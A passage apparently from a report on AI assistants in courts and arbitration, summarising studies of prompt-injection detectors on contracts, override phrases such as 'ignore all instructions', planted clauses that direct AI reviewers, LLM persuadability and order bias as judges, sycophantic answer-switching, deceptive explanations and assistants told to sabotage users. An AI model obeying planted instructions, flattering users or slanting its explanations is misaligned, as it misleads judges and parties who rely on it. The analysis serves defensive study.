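Companies sell or give away small programs that scan incoming text for prompt injection before it reaches the main model. These classifiers score each passage between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven of them on legal contracts. All three researchers work for Ivo AI, a company that uses AI to review contracts, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

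They first ran the detectors on genuine contracts with nothing planted in them, 683 from their own company's work and 510 from a public collection. This gave each detector's *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The worst detector flagged 92% of the company's contracts and all the public ones. Four of the eleven detectors flagged more than 40% of the contracts in each set. One flagged no clean contracts, but it hardly ever flagged an attack either.

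Contract length is part of the problem. Most detectors can only process a few hundred words at a time, so the researchers cut each contract into pieces and counted it as flagged if any piece was flagged. The typical contract had 13 pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 12% of contracts that length. The longest contract had 358 pieces and would almost certainly be flagged. Real errors are not independent, since some contracts score high throughout, but the example shows how a detector that looks good on short messages can become useless on long documents.

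The researchers then planted nine kinds of instruction in 60 contracts from each set. For example, a buyer's assistant might be looking for *service-level commitments* (promises about matters such as uptime), and the planted text would tell it to record that there were none. The researchers compared each doctored contract with its clean original. The best detector usually gave the doctored copy a higher score, but it often did the same when the added text was harmless, so it was largely detecting that the contract had been edited.

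When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of clean contracts, that detector caught 38% of the attacks in the company's contracts and 31.5% of those in the public ones. Five simple search patterns for well-known attack phrases caught 22%, with false alarms on at most 0.3% of contracts. No detector both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than these patterns. Heimann and colleagues concluded that none of the eleven detectors was usable for this purpose.

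False alarms would be a bigger problem in a court, because attacks there would be rare. In the invented court system from earlier, 50 of the 10,000 cases carry an attack. A detector that caught 38% of attacks with 1% false alarms would find 19 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 100 clean files, which staff might be able to handle. The worst detector would wrongly flag about 9,200, and staff would soon stop looking at its warnings.

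Injected instructions are hard to detect in legal documents because legal prose is full of commands, such as what a supplier shall deliver and when a customer must pay. Contract clauses also often override one another with phrases such as "notwithstanding any other provision", which resemble an injection telling a model to set aside its earlier instructions. One detector scored the contract phrase almost as high as the attack phrase. Some clauses now address AI reviewers for legitimate reasons. A clause asking them to state the contract's effective date in every summary is harmless, but one asking them to record that the contract contains no service commitments is harmful. Both are polite, visible and grammatically alike, so a detector has to predict the effect of following them.

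Heimann and colleagues tested eleven detectors on 504 short sentences, varying what the instruction asked for separately from how it was phrased. Adding a stock attack phrase to the start of a sentence raised one widely available detector's average score from about 0.04 to 0.94, but the same detector flagged harmful and harmless instructions about equally often. Seven of the eleven gave a lower score to an instruction that named an AI system than to the same instruction addressed to "you", although naming an AI system should arouse suspicion. Surrounding text also made attacks harder to detect. One detector flagged three out of four blunt instructions when they were presented alone, but only 2% when they were placed inside a contract.

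Large language models did far better. The researchers gave two of Anthropic's models a written test based on whom a passage was addressed to and what effect it would have. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, raised no false alarms on either set of contracts and scored every doctored contract above its original. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper, wrongly flagged 1.7% of the company's contracts, 5% of the public ones, and most of the harmless requests to AI reviewers. When Haiku screened everything and Opus rechecked only what Haiku flagged, the pair caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

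The models also caught some passages that contained no command. For instance, some claimed that lawyers for both sides had already confirmed there were no service commitments. Such a claim could lead the assistant to stop looking for them, and all eleven detectors missed it. A counterparty might prefer this method because they could easily explain the passage as a drafting error if anyone objected.

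These results are encouraging for courts, but they come from English-language American business contracts and from attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, because few real ones have been documented. The study measured whether a detector noticed the planted text (c in the earlier formula), so it gives little evidence about m, the chance that the text would have changed the assistant's answer. The detector raised no false alarms in 683 contracts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be around 0.4%, or about 40 honest files in 10,000. A language model that screens documents also has to read them, so an attacker who knows about the screening can plant instructions for it too.

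Heimann and colleagues also left out text hidden by formatting, the method used in both court cases. This omission matters less than it seems in one respect, because software extracts white text as ordinary text, which a screening model could then check. But the extracted text does not show that the words were white. Their color is the best evidence of bad faith, and it is recorded only in the original file.

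### What each check can catch

| What someone has planted | Reading the printed page | Comparing the extracted text with the page | Screening with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible command | Shows at most an odd gap | Reveals it | Can recognise the command, but not that it was invisible |
| Invisible false fact | Shows at most an odd gap | Reveals it | Likely to miss it |
| Visible clause that directs AI reviewers | Reveals it, if someone reads that page | No difference to find | Caught most of them in the contract tests |
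| Visible false statement | Reveals the words, but the reader must know they are false | No difference to find | Likely to miss it |

Reading on paper completely protects a person from invisible text, but it does not protect an assistant that receives the electronic file. White space in Elliott's filings revealed the hidden text, but a more careful person could have put the same words in an ordinary margin. Few people will print four hundred pages of exhibits to look for gaps.

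Extracting the text is the most direct check for hidden words. Sagin recommends the copy-and-paste test before anyone asks an AI tool to draft a reply to an opponent's document, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises American litigators to inspect both filings and the documents that parties exchange before trial. The exchanged documents may be the greater risk, because the other side's lawyers receive them in large volumes and a judge may never see most of them. The test takes seconds for one letter, but a large bundle would need software that turns each page into an image, recognises the words in it and lists any that appear only in the extracted text.

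A court could go further and give its assistant only the text recognised from the page images. Sagin confirms that a system working only from images does not pick up invisible text. But character recognition makes mistakes, especially on poor scans and tables of figures, and an overtime case may depend on whether a time sheet has a 3 or an 8.

CIJMG suggests filters that remove hidden text automatically. These need care because invisible text often has a legitimate purpose. When an office scans a paper document and makes it searchable, the software typically places an invisible layer of recognised words over the picture of the page. A filter that deleted all invisible text would leave the assistant with a blank document. Someone can also edit this layer so that it no longer matches the picture. Comparing the two reveals the change, which a search for white letters would miss. Anyone who finds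 a mismatch should keep the file as it arrived, as Sagin advises, because converting or cleaning it may destroy the evidence.

Judges can also tell the assistant to treat documents purely as material and to ignore any commands in them. This is easy to do and probably helps against clumsy attempts, but the model receives this instruction in the same sequence of text as the documents and may fail to follow it. The sample wording in CIJMG's note also includes a request that, if the assistant finds an injection, it draft a passage that condemns the party and sets the fine at the legal maximum. This is unwise because detectors make mistakes, and a judge who opens a draft with the condemnation already written may be less inclined to ask whether the suspicious sentence was left over from a template. The note gives better advice elsewhere, suggesting that judges first ask the party whether the document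 contains a hidden prompt.

CIJMG also expects critical reading of the assistant's output to neutralise any injection that gets through. This may work when the injection adds a falsehood, but reading the timeline critically won't recover an email that was left out of it. To learn about the email, the judge would have to return to the exhibits, or hear about page 212 from a lawyer who had read them without the same assistant.

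## Arguments that sway the assistant's legal assessment

A party can also influence an assistant just by writing a good brief. The judge and the opponent can read all of it, unlike the hidden sentences in Connecticut and Parauapebas, and nobody breaks a rule if the assistant's assessment leans towards the side with the better-written brief.

The assistant should respond to legal arguments to some extent. Courts hear both parties, a principle called *audi alteram partem*, and a hearing is pointless if no argument could change the result. But if a judge always agrees with the better advocate, the party who can afford that advocate wins. Suttle quotes the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to revise their views in response to argument while avoiding both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness".

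*Persuadability* is how much an AI system's verdict depends on which advocate wrote the arguments. Researchers had tested whether language models answer legal questions accurately and consistently, but according to Suttle, nobody had measured their persuadability.

### Four advocates and twenty AI judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, chosen so that a competent lawyer could argue either side. Five are from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four language models acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and its newer GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told each model to make the strongest honest argument it could in at most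 300 words, and collected 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case.

The researchers then used other prompts to ask a model to decide the case as a court would, given the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party. They tested 20 configurations as judges, mostly pairs in which the same model did more or less *reasoning* (text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers). The two arguments always came from different advocates, which were randomly assigned to the parties. The experiment had 24,000 trials in total.

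Because chance assigned the sides, no advocate systematically got the easier cases. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. The measure records how far a pair of advocates departs from that:

Persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate wins, and n is the total number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 71 of 100 trials and the other wins 29, the score is (71 − 29) / 200 = 0.21. The score runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate, in this case 71%.

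All 20 configurations were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the AI judge. (The highest average score in the detailed results, 0.2008, is closer to 70%.) When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, with the highest figure coming from DeepSeek's chat model. Others can run DeepSeek's published models on their own machines, which Suttle notes may matter a great deal to courts with confidential files. The large commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were harder to sway, with averages between about 60% and 63%.

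The lowest scores are partly noise. A judge that decided every case by coin toss would still score about 0.04. Each average uses roughly 100 trials per pair of advocates, and a fair coin rarely splits 100 tosses exactly in half. The formula counts the size of a lead but not which advocate holds it, so these small random leads don't cancel out.

The researchers also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, although nothing legally relevant had changed. Eight configurations had a consistent *positional bias*, with three favouring the party presented first and five the party presented second. In the overtime case, the order might depend on how the court's software sorts the uploaded files.

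The winner can also change when the order doesn't, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Asked to decide the cases without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, between 8% and 15% of repeated pairs would differ, so the 11% of winners that changed with the order may be ordinary variation. Ordinary variation doesn't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time in its most consistent configuration. That would account for changes in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed the winner in 18%.

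### Why a low score can be a bad sign

A court that chooses the assistant with the lowest persuadability score could get a good judge or a bad one. An AI judge that analyses the case well and sticks to its conclusion whoever is arguing would score near zero, but so would one that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks a winner more or less at random. Each advocate wins about half the time before either judge, so the formula can't distinguish them.

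GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score in the experiment, 0.08, with its reasoning set to the minimum. In this configuration, it also changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed, which is about the rate expected from random verdicts.

To find out which models held to a view, Suttle and Lillis first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it the same case with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the losing side only. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning switched sides in 82% of trials. Two small models from the French company Mistral, which had also looked hard to persuade in the main experiment, switched in 75% and 86%. The large commercial models switched in only 7% to 19%. The large models' low scores therefore seem to reflect their own analysis of the case, whereas the small models' scores probably reflect an inability to weigh two arguments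 against each other.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Suttle and Lillis did not assess whether the decisions were good, and in cases that divided appeal judges there may be no agreed answer to check them against.

In a second version of the one-sided test, the model saw its own earlier decision before it read the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning allowance switched in 55% of trials, up from 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model run with reasoning turned off, went from 29% to 88%. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to switch. The researchers attribute the Claude results to sycophancy, the models' known tendency to agree with the user. This tendency largely disappears when two parties argue and there is no single user's view to agree with.

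A clerk could cause this by accident. Suppose she asks the assistant who should win the overtime case, it answers that the worker should, and she pastes in the employer's brief as her reply. The assistant may change its answer mainly because she appears to disagree. If she tells the judge that it changed its answer after considering the employer's arguments, the judge will probably give those arguments more credit than they deserve.

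### Whether law or style does the persuading

High persuadability would be less worrying if the stronger advocates won by raising better legal points, because a judge is doing her job when she follows the side that found the relevant precedent. Suttle and Lillis looked in several ways for evidence that the stronger advocates won like this.

In one experiment, an advocate argued against a copy of itself that had a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rates ranged only from 51% to 68%, and just one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did. The legal content of the arguments therefore has some effect on which side wins.

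The differences between countries also suggest that the models were responding to the law where they knew it. Models probably know US law best and Irish law least. If only style swayed the models, that knowledge should not make them more responsive to the better advocate, but persuadability was higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. The variation between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40, and with five cases from each country, it could also come from the particular disputes.

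Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both picked GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the AI judges did. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges seem to respond to something that the graduates didn't value. It is hard to say how much this matters, because neither graduate was a judge and they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 or so expected from guessing.

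Some of the features that swayed the models look easy to exploit. Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the advocate who made fewer separate points, while Alibaba's Qwen models preferred the one who made more. The counts are rough, since another model made them and two human annotators agreed on the number of points in only one of 50 texts. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law also did better than those that relied on its purpose, but this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

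A lawyer who knew which model the court used could have an AI tool write fifty versions of her brief, test each one against the opponent's likely reply on a commercial copy of the same model, and file the version that won most often. The judge and the opponent could not tell from the brief how she had chosen it. The judge could still evaluate the arguments by reading the brief, but if she read only the assistant's assessment, she would be relying on a model that the lawyer had already used to select the brief.

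In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle said that a more persuadable decision-maker gives a greater advantage to people who can pay for the best advocates. That concern is fair, but the price of advocacy may change too. The strong and weak advocates in the experiment were all commercially available models, and two of them came from the same company. A worker without a lawyer might gain a lot from a capable model, while a party using an outdated one could lose a case it deserved to win.

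### How human judges compare

The experiment did not include human judges. Suttle acknowledges that the models may be more or less persuadable than judges, and that finding out would require experiments on judges. Court statistics can't settle the question because good lawyers can turn down weak cases, a problem the researchers avoided by assigning the sides at random.

Human judges have weaknesses too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other things with little or no relevance can affect a judge's predictions. Psychologists have also found that judges are prone to *anchoring*, in which a number someone has just mentioned pulls their award or sentence towards it. Suttle describes a study by Posner and Saran in which sympathy for the defendant influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced real judges. The experiment used the 15 appeals because judges who had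 heard the same arguments disagreed about them.

No one has measured a human equivalent of the 11% to 58% range for argument order, but it can't be assumed to be zero. A judge can't hear the same case afresh with the lawyers speaking in the opposite order, so researchers would have to give the two versions to separate groups of judges.

Even if people and models were equally persuadable, courts that used the same model would share its preferences, whereas judges differ from one another. Different models may also share some leanings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared how 26 models and 500 people answered 25 questions on matters the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less and tended to favour the government and companies. An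 individual suing a company might therefore start at a slight disadvantage. The people came from an online survey panel and the questions gave almost no context, so the results only hint at how models would treat a full case file.

AI developers often use models to grade the output of other AI systems. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, selected 45 studies on the security of this practice from 863 works. Positional bias is a known problem in this grading too, and the studies include attacks that make the judging model choose the attacker's answer. This suggests that the order effects in the legal experiment are not limited to law or to the 15 cases tested. However, most of the models that Suttle and Lillis tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by order.

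### An AI arbitrator with a human check

Parties to a dispute can already choose to have an AI system assess their case first. In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties agree to accept the decision of someone other than a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents without a hearing. Both parties have to agree to use it.

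According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

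The association insists that AI alone decides no case. Its president, Bridget McCormack, writes that the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for finding and correcting any errors. She also writes that early testing showed cost savings of at least 35%. But Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying, "The whole concept of an AI arbitrator is to let the AI lead".

Having the parties check the summaries improves on the route from document to decision described earlier. If a builder's claim depends on one email and the summary leaves it out, the builder will notice and complain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their case, and that checking the summaries lets them find out before the decision.

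The parties' approval of the summaries does much less to protect against persuadability. Even if both summaries are accurate, the system may still favour the side whose lawyers wrote better, or whose submission it read first, when it later weighs the case. The human arbitrator then receives a finished draft with reasons and references, which is hard to reject without redoing much of the work the system was supposed to save. An arbitrator who also saw a second draft, produced with the submissions in the opposite order, would at least know when the outcome depended on the order.

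Suttle and Lillis did not test the American Arbitration Association's system, so their percentages don't apply to it. The association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) states that the association trained the system on past construction awards instead of generic legal text. This may make it steadier in routine disputes, which are likely to be more clear-cut than appeals that split a court.

### The annulled award in Quebec

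A Quebec arbitrator appears to have used an AI tool in his reasoning without any such procedure. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care home that sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, which had refused to pay in 2021. Under their agreement, the care home had 90 days to file a formal notice of disagreement, but its association sent one nearly three years later. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025. In August, he dismissed the claim as late.

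The care home and the association asked the court to annul his award. They argued that the law does not let a contract shorten the normal three-year limit for bringing a claim, and that he had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. They inferred the delegation from his legal sources, some of which did not exist. Gowling WLG, a law firm, counts three invented court cases, an invented academic article and an invented arbitral award, along with a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point he cited it for. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes every legal citation as hallucinated, which is slightly too broad if Gowling's count is right.

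Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award on 22 April 2026. He rejected the argument about time limits but accepted the one about delegation. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports his holding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by basing his reasoning on invented sources. Sookman (2026) traces this to the principle that whoever decides a case must also hear it. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision.

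The ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the court considered the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings, and its effect on the award. The effect was large because the false authorities were the only legal support for the central reasoning. Mayer Brown calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning, and summarises the rule as saying that AI may assist a decision but not drive it.

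That rule is hard to reconcile with an arbitration service designed to let the AI lead. The association can reasonably answer that its customers agree in advance to an AI draft and a human review, while the parties in Quebec had chosen a person to decide. The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, and in the association's cases the AI draft is part of what the parties agreed to. The answer would be weaker if a party could show that the human arbitrator had signed the draft without really examining it.

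Nobody in Quebec seems to have tried to influence the AI tool, but the case shows how hard it could be to challenge an award swayed by open persuasion. Judge Sheehan noted that a court asked to annul an award can't reconsider the merits, and that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands. The care home, which lost, could look up the invented sources and prove them false. If the tool had cited only real cases but favoured the authority for its better-written submission, the award would have looked like any other, and the care home would have had little evidence to show a court.

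## Explanations that make a wrong answer convincing

An assistant that assesses a case usually explains its assessment. It might tell the judge that the worker's overtime claim looks weak and explain why, and she uses the explanation to decide whether to accept the assessment. Someone who can rewrite the explanation may therefore change whether she accepts the assessment without changing the assessment itself. An *adversarial explanation* is one whose framing makes a wrong AI answer credible.

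Language models make it easy to support a wrong answer convincingly because they generate explanations the same way they generate any other text. An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a model told to defend the wrong answer can write reasons that read as well as those for the right one.

### Who controls the explanation

The supplier's training affects how confident the model's explanations sound and what kind of evidence they offer. The operator, such as a court or a hospital, may add a template for presenting reasons. Fan and colleagues describe a clinical tool with centrally configured templates, which an attacker could manipulate. An intruder could also put software between the model and the screen. In Fan and colleagues' example of a financial assistant, this software can rewrite the explanation on the web page but can't change the model's calculations.

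Someone with this much access has a reason to leave the answers as they are and change only the explanations, because an organisation that tests an assistant will probably compare its answers with known correct ones. Suppose an assistant assesses 1,000 overtime claims and gets 100 wrong, 50 in favour of employers and 50 in favour of workers. A supplier who wants employers to win makes it support every assessment that favours an employer with page references and statistics, and every assessment that favours a worker with one vague sentence. Judges will probably accept more of the errors that help employers and reject more of the correct assessments that help workers. A test of the answers alone would show a 10% error rate and no bias towards either side.

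The attacker can't choose which cases the assistant gets wrong, so the method suits a supplier with an interest in thousands of cases better than a litigant with only one.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues tested how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with fluent reasons. For questions from a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, they had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, write two to five sentences supporting an answer the researchers had chosen. The 205 participants, recruited at a US university and on an online work platform, each saw 40 questions, 10 with a right answer from the AI and 30 with a wrong one. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or their attitude to AI.

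The researchers' main measure is the *trust miscalibration gap*:

Trust miscalibration gap = mean trust in the adversarial condition − mean trust in the benign condition

The experiment gave people answers with supporting explanations. The answer was wrong in the adversarial condition and right in the benign condition. People who can tell the two apart should trust the wrong answers less, which would produce a clearly negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

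| Group of answers | Trust when wrong | Trust when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

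Participants said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases their trust hardly depended on whether the answer was right. Grouping the results by participants' stated reasons probably exaggerates this, because they gave those reasons after seeing the answer. Someone who spots an error because she knows the subject will probably credit her knowledge. Her low rating then counts in the prior-knowledge group, which leaves the explanation group with people who had no way to notice the error. Across all trials, trust ratings were about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

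Wrong answers were most convincing when they resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and a style of reasoning that suited the subject. The most effective combination had a gap of +0.91. But the design allows 126 combinations, so each averaged only about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones. Chance therefore probably affected which combination ranked first. The advantage of citations and statistics is better supported because it appeared in nearly every subject.

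It is unclear how far these results apply to professionals. The participants were mostly lay people with nothing at stake, and they rated their trust instead of making a decision. A doctor might rate their trust in an answer at five out of seven and still look it up. Education also seemed to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. People with a degree trusted wrong answers 0.5 to 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points less for people without a degree. On the other hand, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and average trust gradually fell during the session. Users would have less reason to become suspicious of an assistant that is nearly always right.

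Participants were much better at distrusting wrong answers in law than in medicine, which is mildly encouraging for courts. But on hard questions in general, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.2 points. Spotting what a two-page timeline has left out would count as hard, even if the dispute itself is simple.

### What a reason adds to a wrong verdict

Fan and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, so their experiment doesn't show how much the explanation itself contributed. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating its effect. Its 589 American participants rated how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 to 5. After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half saw only a verdict that the headline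 was true or false. The others also saw a reason, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The feedback was sometimes wrong.

A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, which is consistent with research on automation bias. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone accounted for most of the change, and the reason made the change 40% to 50% larger. The larger effect on true headlines would suit a party who wants a judge to disbelieve a genuine document, although belief in true headlines may have fallen further only because it started higher.

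Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than right ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations, like fake news, may be more persuasive because of their novelty and emotional content. Another possibility is that correct explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves them little to revise. The researchers did not preregister this comparison of wrong and right explanations, so it deserves less weight than the effect of adding a reason.

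Poor logic weakened the false explanations. Participants believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if true. In the overtime case, the assistant might write that the employer has a written overtime policy and that its managers therefore knew of no unpaid work. A judge can see without opening the file that this doesn't follow. But an attacker can repair the logic by using a false premise. If the assistant writes that none of the supervisors' messages mention unpaid work, the conclusion follows well enough, and the judge would have to read page 212 to find out that the premise is false.

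In the 2024 version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, whose participants did better when they relied on what they knew. However, Danry's participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel well informed. If so, a doctor's sense that she knows a subject is a poor guide to whether an explanation she has just read is correct. Participants who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations either.

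### Explanations fitted to the reader

An attacker with records of how people respond to explanations can use them to estimate what will persuade people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used a statistical model of the reader to design explanations. Each explanation was a set of numbers showing how much each feature of a case, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier offences, counted for or against the AI's prediction.

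Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people across four tasks and used them to train a small neural network to predict what a person would decide, given the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The network was right between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then had a program adjust the numbers in each explanation step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The adjusted numbers still had to support the AI's recommendation, so that the two would not visibly conflict. They did not need access to the AI system that made the recommendations.

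In one task, new participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Li and Yin deliberately set a racist target, to have people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Everyone received the same AI predictions for the same cases, but participants who saw the altered explanations showed a larger racial gap in how often they wrongly predicted reoffending than those who saw standard explanations. They did not rate the altered explanations as less transparent, useful or trustworthy.

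The effects were uneven. Li and Yin used two measures of unfair error in each task, and in three of the four tasks one of them clearly worsened. Their participants were again online workers, who saw only eight facts about a defendant, while a judge who knows the file has more to go on. The experiment still has an advantage over the one by Fan and colleagues because it measured decisions. People's opinions of the explanations would not have shown that their decisions had changed.

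A court or supplier could collect similar data without an experiment, because an assistant's logs may record which suggestions each judge accepted and the explanations that came with them. Li and Yin warn that such data needs protection for this reason. Fitting explanations to the reader can also help. When Li and Yin used their method to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be right, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

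A supplier could unintentionally cause harm if it adjusted explanations to get users to accept more answers, believing that acceptance showed they were satisfied. In the invented court system described earlier, judges adopted 300 of 500 faulty outputs. If more persuasive explanations raised that share from 60% to 80%, judges would make 400 wrong decisions, with no attacker and no change in the assistant's accuracy.

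### AI against expert persuaders

A judge who doubts an explanation can question the assistant, and it will produce further arguments faster than she can read them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models persuade people in this kind of exchange. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

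The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved opinions by a further 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

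The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human message length and speed, its advantage disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

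This suggests that the number of points an assistant offers in support of its answer should not reassure a judge. But the experiments don't show that AI could persuade a judge to make a wrong ruling. The participants were online volunteers discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and nobody argued the other side during the conversation. A judge has to apply the law to a record, hears both sides and usually gives reasons that a higher court can review. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), and professionals know their own fields far better than these participants knew British policy. Hackenburg and colleagues list courtrooms among the face-to-face settings where people might persuade better or worse than they do in text.

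The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This decline helps a voter with months to reconsider more than it helps a party to a lawsuit, because the judge may sign the order the same afternoon.

### Assistants with a built-in slant

The models in these persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade. A court's assistant has no such instruction by default, but whoever writes its standing instructions could add one in a sentence that no judge sees.

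A similar 2024 experiment by Benton and colleagues was closer to a judge's work with a thick bundle than exam questions or headlines are. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision based on 40,000 words of source material. Each had an assistant that the researchers had told either to help or to sabotage them subtly, moderately or aggressively. Of the participants with the helpful assistant, 19% made the wrong decision, compared with 56% of those with the one told to sabotage aggressively, despite a $30 bonus for getting it right.

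The difference of 37 percentage points is the most direct evidence here that a slanted assistant can change decisions as well as opinions. It reflects everything the assistant did, including anything it omitted or misstated, so it can't be attributed to explanations alone. The participants also had no opposing lawyer to point out what they had missed. An aggressive slant may be the easiest kind to expose in a court with an opposing lawyer and more than half an hour to consider the case, so a supplier that wanted to keep its customers would presumably choose a subtler one.

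An assistant can also slant a dispute by arguing one side's case less well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when both sides have equal access. Suppose a landlord and a tenant use the same model to write their submissions, and it writes a forceful argument for the landlord and a hedged one for the tenant. Each sees only their own draft before filing, so the tenant can't compare hers with the landlord's and may conclude that her case is weak.

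A slant can matter even if nobody planned it. Patel and colleagues found that chatbots leaned towards the government and companies, and nothing suggests that developers intended this. A court that used such a model would notice the lean only by comparing results across many cases, because each explanation would read like an ordinary judgement about what is reasonable.

### When the assistant agrees with the question

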